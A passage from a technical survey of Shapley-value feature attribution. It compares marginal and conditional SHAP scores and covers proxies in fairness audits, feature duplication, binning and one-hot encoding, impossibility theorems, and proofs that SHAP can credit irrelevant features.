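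A conditional score of zero does not show that a model treats groups alike. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the protected feature is the square of a feature that the model uses. Suppose the model outputs $x_1$, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the protected feature is $x_1^2$. The average output is 0 whether the protected feature is 0 or 1, so learning its value does not change the expected output, and its conditional score is zero for everyone. But the model outputs 0 for everyone whose protected feature is 0, and −1 or 1 for everyone else.

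There are also simpler ways to look for proxies. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the Shapley calculation, it received credit under the conditional method because it correlates with the other features, whose importance fell. They suggest that a similar analysis could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies too. In the loan example, comparing the refusal rates of 90% and 10% would be enough to reveal the disparity.

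SHAP's tree explainer may also miss proxies. It uses branch counts in place of background data. Kumar and colleagues point out that these counts contain no information about features the model doesn't use, so such features get no credit. In a test by Frye and colleagues, the explainer's scores roughly followed the marginal scores, not the conditional ones.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal scores avoid crediting unused features by breaking the correlations in the data, so they run the model on combinations of values that may never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses both age and possession of a driving licence, where the marginal rule can require predictions for licence holders who are too young to drive. Kumar and colleagues give an example with an engineered feature, $X_3=X_1X_2$. If a person has $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$,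 the third feature must be 6. When only the first two are known, the marginal rule takes the third from other people and might run the model on $(2,3,-1)$.

The model's outputs for such inputs can determine the scores. Suppose again that the two features in the worked example always occur together ($q=1$). The three models below differ only in their predictions for people who have one feature without the other. No such people exist, so the models make the same prediction for every real person. The scores are for someone who has both features.

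| Model | Marginal scores (features 1, 2) | Conditional scores (features 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Supporters of marginal scores would say that these scores correctly distinguish three different formulas, but supporters of conditional scores would reply that the formulas give the same output in every case that could really occur.

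Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this contrast in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the distance between two models by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions over the data. The distance between the models' conditional scores, measured in the same way over all features together, is never larger than the distance between their predictions. Marginal scores have no such guarantee when features are dependent, and can differ widely between models with almost the same predictions. They warn that this may cause trouble for companies that retrain their models periodically, since a new version could give customers much the same predictions with quite different explanations.

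With a trained model, the outputs for unrealistic inputs also depend on how the training method extrapolates beyond its data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines this problem in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error increases. Permutation importance breaks correlations between features in a similar way to some Shapley methods, though it is not one itself. The paper notes that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex would mean evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

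In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the correct ranking was known. Five of the features had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all gave the correct ranking. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still gave the correct ranking, so the error required both correlated features and a flexible model.

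A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was highly correlated with it, so almost no training examples had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$ or the reverse. For those combinations, each tree in a forest predicted an average outcome from one end of the data or the other. Changing $x_2$ alone could therefore change the forest's prediction a great deal, although it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem, because predictions from separately trained networks varied much more in these regions. A marginal score would accurately describe how such a forest responds to $x_2$, but much of that response occurs where the forest had almost no training data.

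Frye and colleagues found similar errors in Shapley scores. They simulated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. Their model detected every outlier, and a correct explanation would give those five features the five highest scores. The marginal explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations had a much lower error rate. The marginal method combines values from different records, so it often created new outliers by mixing features near 0 with features near 1.

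People may nevertheless prefer scores based on unrealistic inputs. One variant of the marginal rule draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the unknown features and makes the inputs less realistic still. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest. Kumar and colleagues warn that scores based on unrealistic inputs can make a discriminatory model look fair.

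### A catch-22, or two questions?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional scores a catch-22. Marginal scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it has seen. Conditional scores avoid this, but calculating them exactly for $d$ features requires $2^d$ distributions, so in practice analysts must add a second model of how the features are related. Analysts must also decide which features count as players, because adding a feature can change the scores even if the model never uses it.

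Chen and colleagues reply that the choice between the two rules depends on the purpose. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while conditional scores are "true to the data" and are better for learning about the real-world relationships in the training data. They tested each rule in a setting meant to suit it.

The first setting was a linear model of loan defaults trained on Lending Club data. Each applicant's features were ranked by marginal or conditional score, then replaced one at a time with their average values, up to ten features. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, because replacing one feature of a linear model with its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal score. The experiment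 also changed each input on its own, which a real applicant often cannot do, since someone who earns more will usually have a lower debt-to-income ratio as well.

In the second setting, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding some noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, at every position in the list.

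Conditional scores helped because they share credit among correlated features. Rozenfeld gives a formula for a linear model with two features, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

The formula for $\phi_2$ is the same with the indices swapped. If the coefficients are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the marginal scores are 2 and 3, and the conditional scores at $\rho=0.9$ are 2.45 and 2.55. If $\beta_1=0$, feature 1 still gets a conditional score of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2x_1$. This score is wrong as a measure of what the model uses, but it can help if the fitting method has dropped a gene that matters.

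Frye and colleagues provide further support for the "true to the data" reading. They used ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had taken ecstasy, to predict whether the person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated scores from how much accuracy each feature added. These scores agreed with the conditional scores for a single model. They also show that, as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional scores approach a description of how well the features predict the outcome. The scores then no longer depend on the details of the model's formula, so they are useful for studying the data and less useful for inspecting the model.

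### A causal objection to conditional scores

Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and argues that only marginal scores are sound. The argument starts from the two orders in which two features can join. If feature 1 causes feature 2, a causal version of the Shapley value uses only the order in which feature 1 joins first. If feature 2 causes feature 1, it uses only the opposite order. The ordinary conditional score is the average of the two. In the worked example with $q=0.9$, the results are:

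| Assumption | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average (the conditional score) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two features may have a common cause and not affect each other. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional scores treat correlation as causation, as if each feature caused the other.

Rozenfeld's arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the scores are meant to be causal. Frye and colleagues interpret them as measuring how far the model depends on the information in each feature. On this reading, feature 2 scores 0.2 because that is the average of two contributions: learning its value first raises the expected output by 0.4, and learning it second adds nothing. This interpretation holds regardless of the causal relationships involved. Rozenfeld's objection does apply to anyone who reads the 0.2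 as the effect of changing feature 2, because changing it has no effect on the output.

Rozenfeld concedes that extrapolation still affects marginal scores, but calls this a practical problem caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and expects that it can often be at least partly fixed. More data would help with rare combinations of features, but not with Kumar and colleagues' engineered feature, because no dataset can contain a person whose third feature differs from the product of the first two.

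### What the two-question reply concedes

In their reply, Chen and colleagues give up the idea that each feature has one correct Shapley score for a given prediction and dataset. Others have accepted this. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also describes each rule as the right answer to a different question. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that asking which of two explanation methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

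The reply also weakens the practical case for conditional scores. Chen and colleagues repeated the gene search using marginal scores with Elastic Net, a fitting method that spreads weight across correlated genes. This worked about as well as Lasso with conditional scores. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Both experiments used linear models, and Chen and colleagues leave open which approach would be better, or even feasible, for more complex ones. They say that attribution currently works best when the features are independent, in which case the two rules give the same scores.

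*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method for analysts who have a model's predictions but cannot run the model. These analysts cannot test how the model responds to new inputs, so they can only use explanations that are true to the data.

Even with full access, the application does not always determine which rule to use. Chen and colleagues favor marginal scores for lending, because a rejected applicant wants to know what the bank's model did. But a regulator who suspects redlining could be examining the same model and the same applicant, and could not rule it out from a marginal score of zero for race.

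## Do duplicated or recoded features change the ranking?

Shapley values depend on which features count as players, as well as on the value function. A dataset can record the same information in one column or several, such as annual and monthly income. If an analyst keeps both columns, each counts as a separate player, which can change the SHAP scores even if every prediction stays the same.

### Adding a copy

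Kumar and colleagues work through a dataset with two features, $A$ and $B$, to which someone adds a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Under the conditional rule, knowing $C$ is as good as knowing $B$, and knowing both is no better than knowing one:

$$v(B)=v(C)=v(BC),\qquad v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC)$$

The three features can join in six orders. $A$ comes first in two of them, and joins after $B$, $C$ or both in the other four. $B$ contributes only if it joins before $C$. It comes first in two orders, and between $A$ and $C$ in one. Therefore

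$$\phi_A=\tfrac13v(A)+\tfrac23\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big],\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13v(B)+\tfrac16\big[v(AB)-v(A)\big]$$

Without $C$, all of these fractions would be one half.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent and each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model outputs $12x_Ax_B$, and the person whose prediction is being explained has a 1 on both. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at its average of 0, and knowing both raises it to 12, so each feature has a Shapley value of 6. If we add $C$, an exact copy of $B$, the values become 8 for $A$ and 2 each for $B$ and $C$, although the model doesn't need to use $C$. With a second copy of $B$, $A$ would get 9, and $B$ and its two copies would get 1 each.

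Adding the copies' scores together doesn't restore the original 6, because they total only 4. $A$'s score rises because a partner now precedes it in two thirds of the orders instead of half. The copy has the opposite effect if the features are substitutes, so that either one alone is worth 12 and so are both together. The scores then go from 6 and 6 to 4, 4 and 4, which raises the total for the information in $B$ to 8.

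If $A$ and $B$ don't interact, $A$ keeps its score, and $B$ and $C$ split $B$'s original score. This can still reverse a ranking, since scores of 5 for $A$ and 6 for $B$ become 5 for $A$ and 3 each for $B$ and $C$. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a feature adds anything to the rest of the data, as *MinShap* (2026) also points out.

The marginal rule assigns a score of zero to a copy that the model does not use. But if the model uses both columns, the scores depend on how it combines them. The four models below make the same prediction for every real person because $B$ and $C$ never differ.

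| Model | Marginal scores ($A$, $B$, $C$) | Conditional scores ($A$, $B$, $C$) |
|---|---|---|
| $12x_Ax_B$ | 6, 6, 0 | 8, 2, 2 |
| $6x_A(x_B+x_C)$ | 6, 3, 3 | 8, 2, 2 |
| $12x_A\max(x_B,x_C)$ | 8, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 2 |
| $12x_A\min(x_B,x_C)$ | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 2, 2 |

In the last row, the marginal rule treats $B$ and $C$ as two parts that are useless without each other, so together they get 8, where $B$ alone would have got 6. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes how someone could exploit this when Shapley values determine payments for training data. Two providers whose data is worthless separately would get half each. If one of them splits its data between two false names, and all three parts are necessary, each name gets a third, so that provider collects two thirds.

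Game theorists call the reverse case the Harsanyi paradox, in which players who bargain as one get less than they would separately. In *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, Besner (2021) cites the explanation that these players trade several "rights to talk" for one. Besner also proves that merging two players leaves everyone's total unchanged if the two don't interact, meaning that each adds the same amount whether or not the other has joined. Copies of a feature do interact, because the second adds nothing once the first is present.

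### A protected attribute and its proxy

Kumar and colleagues apply the derivation to a fairness audit in which $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is an ordinary feature that matches it perfectly. In the numerical example, two auditors correctly calculate Shapley values for the same model and the same person. The auditor who lists only $A$ and $B$ as players finds that $B$ ties with $A$ for first place. The auditor who also lists $C$ finds that $B$ has a quarter of $A$'s score.

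An imperfect proxy also takes credit from $B$. If $C$ matches $B$ for 90% of people, including this person, and the model is still $12x_Ax_B$, the conditional scores are 7.6 for $A$, 2.8 for $B$ and 1.6 for $C$. A company could therefore make a protected attribute look less important by adding close proxies to the list of features, without changing the model. Adding proxies this way would not change the marginal scores, so $B$ would still get 6. But if the company trained its model on $C$ in place of $B$, the marginal score for $B$ would be 0, as in the redlining example. Treating $B$ and $C$ as a single player would avoid splitting the credit, but someone would have to decide which features belong together.

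### Units and categories

Some ways of recoding a feature should make no difference. Under one of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms, a temperature must get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove a broader result for conditional scores, which stay the same under any smooth, reversible transformation of a feature if the analyst rewrites the model to match. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining on the transformed data, which can produce a different model.

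Categorical features are more troublesome. Analysts often replace a feature such as race with one yes-or-no column per category. This one-hot encoding turns one player into several, and analysts then add up the columns' scores to get a score for race. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the score the original feature would get as a single player. In their simulations, it often had the opposite sign. The scores of the other features can change too.

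The same three researchers measured the effect on US census data in an earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021). They trained a random forest on four categorical features and explained 5,000 predictions in two ways: by summing the Shapley values of each feature's columns, and by treating those columns as a single player. The two methods ranked the features differently in 10% of cases. For one person, education looked important with the first method and unimportant with the second. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that summing gives the right answer a "common misconception".

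### Putting ages into bins

Binning replaces exact values with ranges, so it discards information as well as recoding it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia.

One set of tests divided age into bins and retrained the model each time. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where it had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. The dataset has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts the columns of categorical features separately. Retraining also makes these results hard to interpret, because a model that never sees exact ages may actually rely less on age.

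In the other tests, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data that SHAP used, to imitate a company hiding its use of age from an auditor. For one person, dividing age into 12 equal ranges moved it from first place to fifth. They also used a search algorithm to find the bin boundaries that pushed age as far down the rankings as possible, while requiring the scores to add up to the model's original decision at least as often as with equal-width bins. The totals matched the decision for 88.6% of people with two bins and 94.6% with seven. An auditor could catch the remaining cases by comparing the totals with the actual decisions.

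Merging racial categories left fewer such traces. On a second dataset, about who has public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The scores still matched the original decision for 98% of people. However, Hwang and colleagues calculated the importance of race by summing its one-hot columns, and merging categories reduces the number of columns. Part of the drop may therefore come from having fewer players in the Shapley calculation.

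Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, clarifies what the tests with a fixed model measure. Suppose each age is replaced with the midpoint of its bin before it reaches the model. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP then gives exactly the same scores as it would for the original model if the person's age and all the ages in the background data had been binned in this way beforehand. Binning therefore changes both the input and the background distribution, whereas in a pure case of distributional inconsistency the input stays the same.

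Patel then measured the effect of ordinary bins on 120 people from another census dataset, using a fixed random forest and 3, 5 or 10 bins. Binning changed age's score by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP on unchanged data did. With three bins of equal width, the typical change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability, and age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people. But the typical person's three highest-ranked features stayed the same under every binning scheme, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

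The two papers are compatible because Patel reports typical changes from routine bins and counts each of the 12 features once, whereas Hwang and colleagues highlight the largest changes and bins designed to mislead. Routine binning probably matters little to someone who reads only a list of the top three features, and more to someone who compares the sizes of the scores. Patel's results offer little reassurance about a company that picks its bins with an audit in mind.

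### Two impossibility theorems

Recoding raises the question of whether scores from different settings can be consistent with each other. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) prove two theorems about this, one on scores for individuals and for a whole dataset, and the other on scores for a model and for the data it predicts.

The theorem about individuals and datasets applies to marginal contribution importance (MCI), which gives a feature its largest marginal contribution to any coalition instead of its average one. MCI is the only score that meets three conditions:

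- A feature scores at least as much as it adds to all the other features together.
- Removing other features never raises its score.
- Scores are as low as the other two conditions allow.

Harel and colleagues add two requirements of consistency. A coalition's payoff for the dataset must equal the average of its payoffs for individuals, and a feature's score for the dataset must equal the average of its scores for individuals. MCI cannot meet both, because the maximum of an average can be lower than the average of the maximums. Their counterexample has two people and two features. (The paper's own version contains some arithmetic slips, which don't affect the conclusion.)

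| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of feature 1 alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff of feature 2 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI scores (features 1, 2) | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Shapley values (features 1, 2) | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |

The two people's MCI scores average 1 and 1.5, but the dataset's scores are 0.5 and 1. The average of the two people's Shapley values does equal the dataset's, as additivity guarantees, so this theorem is not an objection to Shapley values. The theorem does rule out the usual global SHAP score, which averages absolute values. If a feature's Shapley value is +4 for one person and −4 for another, the average is 0 but the global SHAP score is 4.

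The theorem about models and data is aimed at SHAP. It combines three properties:

- Data-model consistency: if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, every feature has the same score in the model as in the data.
- Dummy feature: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature scores zero.
- Triviality: if a coalition has a non-zero payoff, at least one of its members has a non-zero score.

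Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and height alone determines the outcome. One model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches, and both predict perfectly. In each model, the unused measurement must score zero. By data-model consistency, the data's scores must match both models' scores, so both measurements score zero in the data. Any other feature also scores zero, because neither model uses it. Triviality then implies that every coalition has a payoff of zero, even though height determines the outcome.

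### Why the height example matters

Researchers often train a model to learn about the world, for instance to find out which measurements predict a disease. Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model's scores describe the disease, because two perfect models can give all the credit to different features, as in the height example. Harel and colleagues describe a realistic version that uses two standard methods to fit a regression to a pair of identical features. Lasso puts all the weight on one feature, while ridge regression divides it equally, and the predictions are the same.

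They also give an example in which adding one feature gives another misleading credit. Smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. A researcher has no data on smoking. Earaches alone don't help predict cancer, so they score zero. Once the researcher adds gum to the dataset, earaches become informative, because someone who chews gum without an earache is more likely to be a smoker. Earaches now get a non-zero score, although they have nothing to do with cancer.

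### Which premise should go?

Supporters of marginal scores can reject data-model consistency, since they want scores to distinguish models with different formulas even when the models make the same prediction for every real person. This reply is coherent, but it means they can no longer infer facts about the disease from a model's marginal scores.

Supporters of conditional scores can reject the dummy property instead. Harel and colleagues treat it as a property of SHAP, but the conditional scores in SHAP's original definition lack it. Under conditional scoring, centimetres and inches get equal credit in both models. The scores are then the same for both models and can also match the data, so there is no contradiction.

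Rejecting triviality is less promising. Shapley values don't always satisfy it, because a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel out. But efficiency leads to nearly the same absurdity, because if all the scores are zero, nobody's outcome can differ from the average.

Using conditional Shapley values brings back the problem of duplicated features. If height is the only thing that matters and raises someone's predicted risk by 10 points, but the data record it in both centimetres and inches, each column scores 5. Deleting the inches column doubles the score for centimetres to 10, even though the researcher has learned nothing new about height or the disease.

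## Do the axioms guarantee that the scores measure importance?

Shapley's theorem shows that only one rule satisfies the four axioms, but not that a measure of importance has to satisfy them, or that any rule satisfying them measures importance. Some critics doubt the additivity axiom. Others have built models whose scores satisfy every axiom but give credit to features that could not have changed the prediction.

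### The least innocent axiom

Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom each restrict how a rule divides the payoff of one game, while additivity links its divisions across different games. If musicians split their combined concert and recording income, additivity requires each of them to get the same total as if they had split the two incomes separately, though real musicians might negotiate a different division. Kumar and colleagues cite a 1994 textbook in which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the null-player axiom).

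The uniqueness theorem needs additivity, because other rules satisfy the remaining axioms. Kumar and colleagues describe one that gives null players zero and divides the payoff equally among everyone else, so the three musicians in the earlier example would get 300 each. In a linear model where one feature adds 4 points and another subtracts 1, both would score 1.5. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity therefore seems necessary for the scores to be of any use in explaining a linear model. The uniqueness theorem also needs the null-player axiom. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states that this axiom follows from the other three, but dividing every payoff equally among all the players satisfies those three and still gives null players a share.

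For models, adding two games means adding their outputs. If a lender adds the points from two models, additivity requires a feature's score in the total to be the sum of its scores in the two models, which seems reasonable. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) defends the axiom as consistency across independent contributions to a prediction, and notes that relaxing it would allow more attribution rules but lose the classical uniqueness result. The defence is weaker when the output isn't a sum. If the lender approves everyone with at least 100 points in total, the approval decision is not the sum of the two models' outputs, so additivity does not connect its explanation to theirs.

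Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from strong monotonicity instead of additivity, so rejecting additivity is not enough to reject the Shapley value. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) includes monotonicity among its axioms, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats linearity as an extra property of the Shapley value. The equal-split rule violates strong monotonicity. If the first feature in the linear model adds 6 points instead of 4, both scores rise from 1.5 to 2.5, although the second feature's contribution hasn't changed. Like additivity, strong monotonicity compares different games, but it is harder to object to.

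### Equal shares for unequal features

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a model that multiplies its features, $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$. The features are independent and each has an average of zero. The payoff of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

If any feature is unknown, the second product contains a zero, so the payoff is zero. A feature therefore contributes only when it joins last, and it then contributes the whole prediction. Each feature joins last in $1/d$ of the orders, so it scores $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. For $x=(10,1)$, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5.

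Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Replacing either feature with its average would reduce the output from 10 to 0, so the two features account equally for the difference from an average case. But someone deciding which input to change would want to know that raising the first by 1 gives an output of 11, while raising the second by 1 gives 20. Kumar and colleagues say that, for this purpose, Shapley values are as uninformative about products as the equal-split rule is about linear models.

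They present the example as a problem with additivity, but the equal scores follow from efficiency and symmetry alone. The payoffs are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the two players are interchangeable, and any rule that satisfies those two axioms has to give them 5 each. The difference between 10 and 1 is lost before the axioms apply, when the value function turns the model into a game.

Changing the background distribution restores the difference. If both features have an average of 1 instead of 0, the payoff is 1 when neither feature or only the second is known, and 10 when only the first or both are known. The scores for the same model and input are now 9 and 0.

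### Features that could not have changed the prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a separate criticism based on logic. It compares Shapley scores with a yes-or-no test of whether a feature matters to a particular prediction.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction.

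One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features, and all eight combinations of them are equally common. It outputs the second feature if the first is 1, and the third if the first is 0. For example, a lender might judge returning customers only on their repayment record and new customers only on their income. Of two returning customers with high incomes, the one with a good repayment record gets a loan (output 1) and the one with a bad record does not (output 0).

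For the rejected customer, the only minimal sufficient set consists of customer status and repayment record. Income is irrelevant because a returning customer with a bad record is rejected at any income. For the accepted customer, status and record are sufficient, and so are record and income, because someone with a good record and a high income gets a loan under either policy. All three features are therefore relevant. The payoffs are as follows.

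| Features known | Accepted customer | Rejected customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Status | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Record | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Status and record | 1 | 0 |
| Status and income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Record and income | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

For the accepted customer, status adds nothing if it joins first or last. It adds 0.25 if it joins after record alone, and subtracts 0.25 if it joins after income alone. Each of these last two cases occurs in one order out of six, so the contributions cancel:

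$$\phi_{\text{status}}=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0.25)+\tfrac16(-0.25)+\tfrac13(0)=0$$

For the rejected customer, income adds 0.25 if it joins first, 0.25 if it joins after record alone, and nothing otherwise:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(0.25)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(0.25)+\tfrac13(0)=0.125$$

| | Status | Record | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted customer | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Rejected customer | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |

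A relevant feature scores zero in the first row, and an irrelevant one has a positive score in the second.

The zero in this example is not very alarming, because changing the accepted customer's status alone would not have changed the decision. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a more troubling case with only two features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. The four combinations are equally common, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$.

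Fixing the first feature guarantees the output of 1, and changing it is the only way to get a different output. The second feature is irrelevant. The payoffs are 0.75 with neither known, 1 with the first known, 1.25 with the second known, and 1 with both known, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

The feature that determines the output gets no credit, and the irrelevant feature gets all of it. Replacing 1.5 with $1+2\alpha$ and −0.5 with $1-6\alpha$ gives a family of such models, in which the first feature always scores 0 and the second scores $\alpha$, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

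### What the proofs cover

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such cases exist for Boolean functions, whose features and output are all 0 or 1, with arbitrarily many features. Each result says that, for the stated number of features $n$, at least one function and one input have the problem:

- An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score (any $n\ge3$).
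- A relevant feature has a score of zero (any odd $n\ge3$).
- Both happen at the same input (any even $n\ge4$).
- An irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value (any $n\ge4$).

The proof of the first result uses a strict rule and a lenient one that accepts everyone the strict rule accepts, plus some others. The lenient rule applies to people who have an extra feature, and the strict rule applies to everyone else. If someone has the feature but both rules reject them, the feature is irrelevant, because they would be rejected with or without it. But the feature raises the average output over all possible inputs, so its score is positive.

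In an example of the fourth result, a classifier outputs 1 if the fourth feature is present and exactly one of the other three is missing. When all four are present, the output is 0. The first three features alone guarantee that output, yet they score −0.12 each, and the irrelevant fourth feature scores 0.17.

These proofs assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely (a uniform distribution). This makes the features independent, so the dispute between the marginal and conditional rules does not affect the results. For the first three problems, Huang and Marques-Silva also prove lower bounds on how many functions are affected, but the bounds are loose. With four features, the bound for the first problem is about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, far below the true number.

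The uniform distribution matters more for some failures than for others. Suppose that, in the two-feature model, the first feature equals 1 with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, independently. The scores become

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-p_1)(1-2p_2),\qquad \phi_2=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Unless everyone has the first feature, it scores exactly zero only if $p_2=0.5$. With $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.4$, it scores 0.05 and the irrelevant feature scores 0.3. The irrelevant feature outranks the relevant one in magnitude whenever $p_2$ is below 0.75. At $p_2=0.9$ the order reverses, with scores of −0.2 for the relevant feature and 0.05 for the irrelevant one. The exact zero is a coincidence of the chosen distribution, but the irrelevant feature gets credit unless everyone has the first feature or everyone has the second.

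Later papers address the objection that Boolean functions are a special case. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) finds the same failures in classifiers with more than two classes and with features that take several values. Averaging class numbers makes little sense if the classes are categories, which is partly why Létoffé and colleagues turned to regression models, whose outputs are quantities.

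*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) brings these results together and extends the two-feature example to real-valued inputs. In one model, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the relevant one scores 0 while the irrelevant one scores 0.5. That model's output jumps at certain points, so the paper also constructs a model with the same scores that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The 2024 paper proves that examples exist among arbitrarily smooth models. When outputs are real-valued, which features are relevant can also depend on the threshold chosen for how large a change counts as a different prediction.

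### How often the failures occur

Huang and Marques-Silva calculated the exact scores for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features at each of their 16 inputs. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 11.9% a relevant feature scored zero.

These percentages count a function as failing if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 inputs. The rates are lower when each input is counted separately. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases, and a relevant feature scored zero in at most 4%. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in about 1,500 of the roughly one million cases.

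They also tested models built from datasets, and two decision trees that other researchers had published. The table shows how often an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one.

| Models | Inputs tested | Share with a misordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on six Boolean datasets | 3,200 in total | 31% overall, 3–59% by dataset |
| Published tree for diagnosing meningitis | 768 | 20% |
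| Published tree for judging whether a melon is ripe | 486 | 17% |
| Decision diagrams built from five datasets | 66–200 per dataset | 12–33% by dataset |

Relevant features with a score of zero were much rarer. The trees trained on the six Boolean datasets had none, and the meningitis tree had two among its 768 inputs.

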